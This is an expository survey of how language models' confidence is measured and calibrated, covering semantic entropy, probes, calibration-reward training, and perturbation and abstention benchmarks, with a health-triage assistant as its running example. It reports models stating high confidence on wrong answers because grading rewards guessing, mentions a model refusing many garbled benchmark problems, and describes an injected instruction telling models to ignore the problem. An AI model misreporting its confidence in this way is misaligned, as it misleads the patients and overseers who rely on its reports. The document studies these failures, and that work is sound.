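Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model usually judges. The first three form one group and the other two are on their own, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With pⱼ for the share of group j, semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

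The entropy would be zero if all five answers meant the same and ln 5, about 1.61, if all five differed. Without grouping, the evaluator would count five different strings and get 1.61, which overstates the disagreement. Entropy is not a probability, so using it in a rule such as "act above 95%" requires a correction fitted to cases with known answers. A judge may also wrongly group "4 g" with "4 g, but less if you weigh under 50 kg", although the difference matters to a patient under 50 kg.

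Agreement can't catch an error that the model makes every time, because it measures how often the model gives an answer, not how often the answer is right. If the answer had been "40 g" in all five samples, the semantic entropy would have been zero. The paper in *Nature* therefore covers only arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of each kind. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the end of 2024, for the birthday of one of the researchers, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Checking for agreement between attempts would catch this error. They also asked it how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, so the more common answer had at least 50% agreement, even though the right answer is 1.

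For the same reason, agreement between runs would not help the health service if its assistant were the consistent one described earlier, which is wrong about the same 100 patients in every run. Every case would score 100%, so AUROC would be 0.5. If the service instead had the assistant that is right about each patient nine times in ten, repetition would help a lot, because the majority answer over ten runs would be right for almost everyone.

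### Probes that read internal activations

At each layer of its network, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small model that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A researcher records h for many questions with known answers and chooses w and b so that the score predicts whether the model is right. The researcher then applies the probe to new questions.

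Kadavath and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). One of their methods reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before it has written anything, and estimates the chance that the model can answer. If the score is low, the assistant could refer a patient to a clinician before giving any advice.

A probe needs labelled cases. It also needs access to the model's activations, which a health service that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. A probe may also learn to detect the topic of a question instead of whether the answer is right. If the model does well on cardiology and badly on dermatology, such a probe can score well, but it won't help tell good cardiology advice from bad.

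### The signals compared on medical, legal and financial questions

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared many of these methods on the same answers. They collected 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The estimators that needed training learned from 10,000 questions, and the tests used about 52,000 others from six separate benchmarks covering medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. These are five of the results, averaged over models and benchmarks:

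| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |
| Statistics of token probabilities | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| Probe applied to each stretch of reasoning | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
| Classifier that reads the whole written response | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 |
| The same classifier, with the steps marked | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 |

Verbalized confidence had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 that comes from assigning 50% confidence to every answer. Comparing it with the other four methods is somewhat unfair, because they had 10,000 graded examples to learn from and it had none. Temperature scaling would probably remove much of its calibration error but leave its AUROC unchanged. Even the best AUROC in the study was only 0.672, which means that a clinician comparing a random right answer with a random wrong one would see higher confidence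 on the wrong one about a third of the time.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that calibration and discrimination persistently trade off against each other. The table only weakly supports this, since the best-calibrated method has an AUROC within 0.002 of the best. There is better support for their other main finding, that more elaborate ways of processing the activations were no more reliable than simple ones. This suggests that the activations they used, one set per stretch of reasoning, don't contain enough information. On the medical test set, MedMCQA, nearly every method had a flat calibration curve, meaning that accuracy hardly rose with confidence.

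The study left out agreement among samples because generating several long responses to every question would have taken too much compute. A language model graded the open-ended answers, so some of the grades are presumably wrong.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. They asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to answer questions from six sets and give the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

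The average combines tests with very different results. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, which they answered correctly 58.6% of the time. On easy science and reading questions, every model except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was underconfident. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

Tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model gets a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables give the actual probability. On average, the models stated a probability of 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin,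 where it was 92.0%.

The simplest explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty, but not enough. Suppose a model's confidence c depends on its accuracy a as follows:

c = m + k(a − m)

If k were 1, confidence (c) would always equal accuracy (a). If k is between 0 and 1, overconfidence is c − a = (1 − k)(m − a), so the model is overconfident when its accuracy is below m and underconfident when it is above. A straight line through the two LifeEval results has k of about 0.56 and m of about 66%. Any signal that is noisy or responds too weakly to changes in accuracy would produce the same pattern, so this account does not require a general tendency toward high confidence.

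The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their score was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. Their confidence also followed the actual probability closely (a correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 for the chat models). But the answers to LifeEval are in public tables, which the models may have seen in training, and the task is unusual. Reasoning models can still be overconfident on other tasks, such as the logic problems.

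Eleven of the twelve models in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) were also overconfident, with average confidence above their accuracy. The exception, a Claude model, had average confidence 2.5 points below its accuracy. The GPT model's excess was 10.8 points, but only 0.4 points when the estimate came from the model's rating of its ability instead of its confidence. Measured overconfidence therefore also depends on how the evaluator phrases the request.

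### What preference training does to calibration

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a model that gives some group of statements too much or too little probability can improve its score by correcting that probability. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models tend to be calibrated at the end of pretraining.

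Later training stages have different goals. In preference training, people compare answers, and the developer tunes the model toward the ones they prefer. The best-known evidence of how this affects calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy. The match was much weaker after reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards preferred outputs.

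The charts cover one old model and show token probabilities, not confidence that the model wrote out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a similar pattern for written confidence. In the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, average written confidence was about 50% or less, depending on the experiment. In the version tuned to follow instructions, it was about 88%.

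The reason tuning raises confidence is less certain. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may prefer answers that sound sure, in which case training would reward them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that tuning often sharpens the model's probabilities, making the most likely token even more likely. Neither measured how much of the overconfidence these mechanisms explain.

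### The reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues have a different explanation, with one part for each stage of training. The first part covers why models make errors at all. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear often enough in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

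In that title, "calibrated" means that the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text match how common they are. The title doesn't imply that a system has to make false claims to report honest confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never make anything up.

The second part explains why the errors survive later training: right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. If an error costs λ points instead of nothing, the expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

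p − (1 − p)λ

which is positive only if p > λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets λ = t/(1 − t). That gives a penalty of 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the middle case, but their formula gives 3.)

Take a test of 100 questions on which a model is certain of 60 answers and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40:

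| Penalty for an error | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | −200 | 60 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the model that guesses when uncertain scores ten points higher than one with the same knowledge that abstains. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the best-known benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in their instructions and set the penalty for wrong answers to match it. They don't think extra tests for hallucination would be enough, because developers care most about the main leaderboards.

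The arithmetic is right, but there are several objections to it as an explanation of overconfidence. One is that it explains why models answer but not why they state 95% confidence in the answer. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't take stated confidence into account, so a model could guess and write "25%" without lowering its score. Something else must raise the stated confidence, and preference training is an obvious candidate.

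Rewarding a model only for correct answers leaves its confidence unsupervised, which can make that confidence worse, though not on every test. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with this kind of reward. On new problems from the same source, its ECE hardly changed (0.208 before, 0.211 after), but its AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609. In a similar experiment on another model, Wang, Luo and colleagues found a slightly lower ECE on mathematics and a higher one on other subjects.

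A second objection is that a penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model has some signal of its own errors. If a model always counted two Ds in DEEPSEEK, with confidence above a 90% threshold for answering, it would answer and lose nine points each time. It would not learn to abstain from its score alone. The remedy in that case is a better model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

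Stating a threshold in the instructions would probably also do little by itself, since models that were told about explicit penalties in the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues still answered nearly every question. But Kalai and colleagues are mainly trying to change what developers train for, and that experiment didn't test whether training under penalties works. They concede that the ideal penalty depends on how much harm an error would do in each application, which no general benchmark can reflect.

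### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

Developers could correct the confidence a model states if its activations carry a usable signal of its errors. Miao and Ungar looked for such a signal in small models from three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all released before 2025) on four benchmarks.

Researchers first asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly. They then trained two linear probes on the model's activations. The first predicted this accuracy using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer, and the second predicted the model's stated confidence using those from a prompt that asked only how sure it was. In the pretrained Qwen model, the first probe explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second about 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

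Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information needed for honest confidence but that the number it writes doesn't reflect it.

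They also showed that the second direction affects what the model writes. Adding a multiple of a confidence direction to Mistral's activations raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 64.7% to 99.0%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 23.1%. Calibration improved by a factor of four to seven with a method that reads the accuracy signal in one pass, then shifts the stated confidence to match it in a second pass.

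The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Activations along different directions often rise and fall together, so two probes can have nearly orthogonal weights and still give related readings. Miao and Ungar also estimated the directions by subtracting the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence ones, and doing the same for accuracy. The cosine then reached +0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response. They take this to mean that solving a problem disrupts the model's assessment of itself.

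That may be true of small models without special training, but it doesn't fit the reasoning models on LifeEval, whose stated confidence closely followed the truth after they worked through the question. Miao and Ungar's result is best read as evidence that stated confidence can miss information that a probe can find. How much it misses in the large models of 2026 is unknown, because outsiders can't read the activations of most of them.

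### Training with a calibration reward

Another approach is to reward the model for accurate confidence directly. Damani and colleagues proposed the standard version, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence c. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

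The first term rewards being right and the second is the Brier score with a minus sign. A right answer at 95% earns 0.9975 and a wrong one loses 0.9025. At 50%, the figures are 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

The model earns the highest average reward when its stated confidence c equals p, the chance that its answer is right. That average is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so deliberately giving a bad answer with low confidence does not increase the reward. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, writing "95%" earns −0.33 on average, and writing "30%" earns 0.09.

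Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an algebraically equivalent reward to train a model on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors made with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. For a health service, this drop in confident errors matters more than the ECE, because confident errors get past a threshold.

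### CalibSFT and CALIBER

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, so a model that almost never writes "30%" will rarely be rewarded for it, even when "30%" would have earned more. Wang, Luo and colleagues show that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already writes it. After RLCR training, their model still mostly wrote a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, which is another instance of the hard-easy effect.

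One remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before the reinforcement learning. The developer samples 50 responses to each training question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were correct and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not). If 40% of the responses to a question were correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the success rate. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at every target value, so it learns to write low confidence values as well as high ones. It learns to copy the reasoning only from correct responses.

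Wang, Luo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
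| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. The full procedure removed about three quarters of the calibration error on mathematics and about 60% on the other subjects, leaving an ECE of 0.182 on the latter, which is still too high for most decisions with a fixed threshold. Discrimination improved much less on those subjects, and CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC there from 0.657 to 0.612.

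CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, has a model state its confidence before and after it reasons. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence is trained to match its success rate over many attempts. Afterwards it has a specific answer, so its confidence is trained to match whether that answer is right. The two confidences can therefore differ. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by about 5 points on average after reasoning when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

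Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and compared CALIBER with a version of RLCR under the same conditions. On new mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.028 for the smaller model but only from 0.029 to 0.022 for the larger one, which had little room to improve. These figures are slightly flattering to every method, because the researchers chose the best stage of training using the same problems. They made no such choice on the unfamiliar sets:

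| Unfamiliar benchmark | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The figures are expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This training worked worst on SimpleQA, where the models were right only about 5% of the time. Nearly every answer there deserved very low confidence, but the gap was still 30 to 40 points after training. For the larger model, a rival method had a lower ECE than CALIBER on SimpleQA, though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

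Another competing method obtains the model's confidence only before the reasoning. On mathematics with the 30-billion-parameter model, its ECE was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was only 0.508.

In both experiments, "unfamiliar" means from a different benchmark. The questions are complete, and each has an accepted answer that a program or another model can use to grade the response. Finlay and colleagues leave longer conversations and tool use to future work. A calibration reward also requires knowing soon afterwards whether the answer was right. If an assistant tells a patient to stay at home, the health service may not find out for weeks whether that advice was right, or may never find out if the patient goes to another hospital.

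## Repeated, reworded and altered questions

The experiments above mostly used one fixed wording for each question. To measure consistency and robustness, researchers use perturbation tests, in which they change a question with a known answer in a controlled way and compare the model's results before and after the change.

### How to build a perturbation test

The tester changes a question in a way that should either keep the correct answer the same or alter it in a way she can work out. For example, the original question might be "A child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kg. What is the dose?"

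| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same text, sent again | 300 mg |
| Paraphrase | "How much paracetamol should a 20 kg child get at 15 mg per kg?" | 300 mg |
| Irrelevant added text | "Her brother weighs 30 kg." | 300 mg |
| Changed numbers | The child weighs 24 kg | 360 mg |
| Changed answer options | "None of the other answers" replaces "300 mg" in a list of options | "None of the other answers" |

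The tester then compares the two versions of each question. Some answers break (right before the change, wrong after it) and others get fixed, so

change in accuracy = (fixed − broken) / number of questions

Average accuracy can change little even when many individual answers change. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) compared answers to medical exam questions given directly with answers given after written reasoning. Asking for the reasoning changed 17.9% of the answers from right to wrong and 12.2% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than 6 points, although 30% of the answers had changed.

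### The same question ten times

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true, ten times with the same prompt, and marked an answer right if it matched the article's finding. They ran the test in 2024 and repeated it in 2025 with a newer model.

| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
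|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses with ten right answers | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses with ten wrong answers | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

In the 2025 results, ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8% of the hypotheses, which matches the consistency figure in the journal article. It was right all ten times on 72.9% and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. It changed its answer at least once on the remaining 13% or so. Press coverage stressed inconsistency, and SciTechDaily wrote that ChatGPT gave consistent results in only about 73% of cases, a figure that leaves out the hypotheses it got wrong all ten times.

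The last row of the table is more worrying. Cicek and colleagues don't give the share of hypotheses that the articles supported, but their other figures set a minimum. Let s be that share and a the model's accuracy on supported hypotheses. Then

0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

ChatGPT can't have been right on more than 100% of the supported hypotheses, so at least (0.80 − 0.164)/(1 − 0.164), or about 76%, of all the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "supported" would therefore have scored at least about 76%, with perfect consistency. It would have scored higher than ChatGPT if ChatGPT was right on fewer than 96% of the supported hypotheses.

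Washington State University's headline, *AI gets a D*, is based on a "chance-adjusted" accuracy of 60%. That figure assumes a 50% chance baseline: (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If the baseline is instead the accuracy of always giving the same answer, the formula gives 0.16 at most. The D was therefore too high a grade, and the model's main fault was a tendency to say yes. Repeating a question does little to expose this tendency, because the model was wrong all ten times on 13.9% of the hypotheses.

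It is less clear that the test measured reasoning. ChatGPT had to predict the result of one study, but a hypothesis may be true even if one study failed to support it, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge. No marketing professors did the same task for comparison.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known test with changed numbers is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, by up to 15%. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added one clause that looked relevant but wasn't. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not really reason.

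*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the open models, all with under 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The original score comes from 100 questions, so for a model with 80% accuracy it has a standard error of 4 points, and a drop of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The 5,000 new questions are also less informative than 5,000 independent ones, because a model that fails one version of a problem will often fail the others. The paper allowed for this by giving each template its own level of difficulty in the statistical model.

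They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Adjusting for the size of the numbers removed the significant effect in four of the eight models. One of the eight, Microsoft's Phi-2, did about equally well on the original and new problems when it wrote a program and a computer did the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic.

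The critique undermines the general claim that language models can't reason, but it does not show that the older models were robust. If new names and numbers had no effect, about one model in 20 would have shown a significant change by chance, but eight did. Długosz and colleagues also left out the added-clause test, where the largest drops occurred.

### Newer models on reworded and renumbered problems

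Newer models lose much less on these problems. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems from GSM-Symbolic. With written reasoning, its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the modified versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the modified version in 5. If the modifications had no effect, a split at least this uneven among those 23 pairs would occur about 1% of the time. The true probability is higher, because the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 original problems and one awkward problem can account for several of the failures.

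*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 original problems in other ways. The scores below are accuracies that give more weight to heavily altered questions. The first two models are from 2025, and GPT-4o-mini is from 2024.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 |
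| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 |
| Inessential background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 |

Hardly anything affected the two newer models except conflicting instructions, such as an added line telling them to ignore the problem. Golsefid also altered problems so that they had no answer. All the models pointed out missing essential information in 92 to 95% of cases. However, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed out an impossible premise only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number. A language model graded these responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large for grading errors alone to explain.

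*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found larger effects. Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in reasoning mode by an average of 14.7 points, though the samples had only 100 questions. Golsefid discarded noisy versions that had lost a number or changed in meaning, which may explain part of the difference from o4-mini's result.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs would output. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time on the inputs in a public benchmark, but its accuracy fell 19.5 points when the same 684 programs received new inputs. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs than on the original ones.

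Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, list olympiad problems on which small changes to the text lowered leading models' success rates. GPT-5.2's rate on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on another fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. The team picked these examples to show that their method can produce failures, so the figures don't measure how common such failures are. All the percentages are multiples of ten, so each may come from as few as ten attempts. With so few attempts, a fall from six right answers to three could easily be chance.

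Much stranger changes can also have little effect on the strongest models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems in 13 ways, for example by spelling every word backwards or alternating the words of two problems, and told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient, while open models' accuracy fell by up to 54% on average. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the rewritten problems, which the benchmark counts as failures, but a triage assistant would be right to refuse to interpret a garbled message and call a clinician instead.

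In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt and graded only the last. Every open model they tested did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. Prompts with several problems are closer to ordinary use, since patients often ask several things at once.

### Irrelevant text in mathematics problems

The effect of irrelevant sentences on good models depends on the text. Golsefid's results suggest that they no longer lower such models' accuracy on English problems, where Gemini 2.5 Flash lost none. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that the same model lost about 20% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems in Bangla after two irrelevant details were added, each containing one number and fitting naturally into the story. The language may be responsible, or the problems may be harder, or models may be more likely to use an irrelevant number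 than an irrelevant sentence.

*DAGGER* (2026), also in Bangla, supports the last of these explanations. The most harmful additions were quantities that belonged to another person in the story, like the brother's weight in the dose question. Reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points, while ordinary models with older prompting methods lost up to 41. The reasoning models also wrote about five times as many tokens, so some of their resistance to distraction requires more computation.

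*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention, the weight that one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, gave to each part of the problem while writing its answer. The model gave far more attention to the irrelevant text when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The extra attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have gone back over everything when it was failing for some other reason.

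### Changing or removing the answer options

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and 68 remained for which the new option was clearly right. Six models answered both versions of these. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57 (9 percentage points) and o3-mini fell from 65 to 54 (16 points). The four ordinary chat models lost between 26 and 38 points.

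Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medical content hasn't changed. However, the alteration does change the task. In the original question, a model can choose "reassurance" as the most suitable next step without being sure that the other three options are wrong. In the altered version, it has to reject all three. Exam questions often ask for the best option, and the second best may still be defensible. A drop of 38 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but DeepSeek-R1's loss of 9 points is weak evidence that it was merely matching patterns.

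Some smaller models seem to rely on an answer option's position. In one example from *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Google's medical model MedGemma-4B was asked which artery is not a branch of the external carotid, and it correctly chose B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. After the options were shuffled and that artery became A, the model still chose B.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, went further and removed the answer options, testing newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across twelve models and 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two with special medical training lost the most. The lead of large models over small ones from the same company grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so multiple-choice scores understate how far behind the small models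 are, and these are the models a hospital could run on its own computers.

Lucky guesses explain little of the fall in accuracy. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options otherwise. Then 0.823 = k + (1 − k)/4, so k is about 0.76. If lucky guesses were the only cause, removing the options would have lowered accuracy by about 6 points, but it fell by 31. The rest of the fall is presumably due partly to answers that the models can recognize but not recall, and to questions that don't work without options. For example, if someone asks for a vessel that is not a branch of the external carotid, thousands of answers are correct, but a grader with one official answer may accept only the anterior ethmoidal.

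### Why scores fall

The survey by Song and colleagues divides reasoning failures into robustness problems, failures that come from a model's basic design, and limitations specific to one field. A single error can fit more than one type. For example, Phi-2's trouble with large numbers looked like a robustness problem in GSM-Symbolic, but it could equally count as a basic weakness in arithmetic.

Memorization gets the most attention as an explanation. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested it by showing each model only a question's options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them, though those questions may also have been easier. But every model correctly answered more than half of the questions (56 to 71%) without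 being able to reconstruct them. A model may have seen a question it can't reconstruct, but memorization alone is unlikely to explain most of the score. Memorization is a better explanation for GPT-5.2's drop on the programming test, since Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that the new inputs were not much harder.

Faulty questions can lower a model's score even when the model makes no mistakes. Golsefid's automatic checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 generated questions, about 21%, and the clinician working with Bedi and colleagues kept 68 of 100. If the testers had kept the rejected questions, a perfect model could have appeared to lose 20 or 30 points. This is a reason to distrust large drops in studies that altered questions automatically without checking them.

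A model's answers can also vary when the same question is repeated. In the study by Cicek and colleagues, 13% of the hypotheses got mixed answers across unchanged repetitions. A tester who asks each version once will mistake some of this variation for an effect of rewording. She can avoid this by running both the original and the reworded version several times and comparing their success rates. Štefánik and colleagues plan to drop problems that a model can't solve reliably in their original form.

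Even allowing for these faults, reliance on surface cues is still a good explanation for some results, such as MedGemma's fixed choice of B and the errors caused by a brother's weight. The evidence for it is much stronger in small models than in the leading ones. The leading models mostly handle plain rewording well, but their lapses differ from model to model.

### People, and changes that happen in use

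People also overlook impossible premises and use numbers they should ignore, so a drop in a model's score doesn't by itself show that it reasons differently from a person. The medical studies can't settle this, because Bedi and colleagues tested no people and the doctors' scores that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite are for multiple choice only. Doctors would probably lose points without the options too, but nobody knows how many.

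The comparison with people matters for claims about whether models reason. It matters less to the health service, which needs to know how often the assistant will be wrong, whether or not a doctor would make the same mistake. For the health service, it matters more whether the altered questions resemble what patients write. Patients misspell words, mention relatives' illnesses, ask questions based on false beliefs and never supply four answer options, but they don't write in a spiral or spell every word backwards.

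Wording also affects agents on long tasks, and models can give opposite advice to patients who send similar messages. A single-question test needs the fewest resources, so the health service could start there. Clinicians could reword a few hundred past patient messages, and the service could send the original and the reworded version to the assistant several times each. Another clinician should check that both messages in every pair call for the same advice, because "pressure on my chest" and "sore chest" may not.

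## Incomplete questions and conversations with real users

A reworded message is a fair test only if it contains enough information to determine the right advice, and many patients' messages don't. For example, "My chest hurts, what should I do?" has no right answer until the assistant knows how long the pain has lasted, what brings it on and how old the patient is. The assistant should ask for these details or refer the patient to a clinician. A benchmark in which every question has an answer can't show whether an assistant will do either.

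### Questions that have no answer as asked

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and sorts them into six types. The example below about the dog's dose comes from the paper, and the others are made up for the triage assistant.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "What first sets off multiple sclerosis?" |
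| False premise | "Which antibiotic cures flu fastest?" |
| Out-of-date knowledge | "Which flu vaccine are you giving this winter?" |
| Matter of opinion | "Is a knee operation worth the trouble?" |
| Missing facts | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" |
| Unclear request | "Is it safe to take both?" |

A response counted as abstention if it withheld a direct answer, for instance by asking for the dog's weight or pointing out that antibiotics don't work on flu. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. If 200 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the assistant abstains on 120, 100 of them correctly, its recall is 50% and its precision is 83%.

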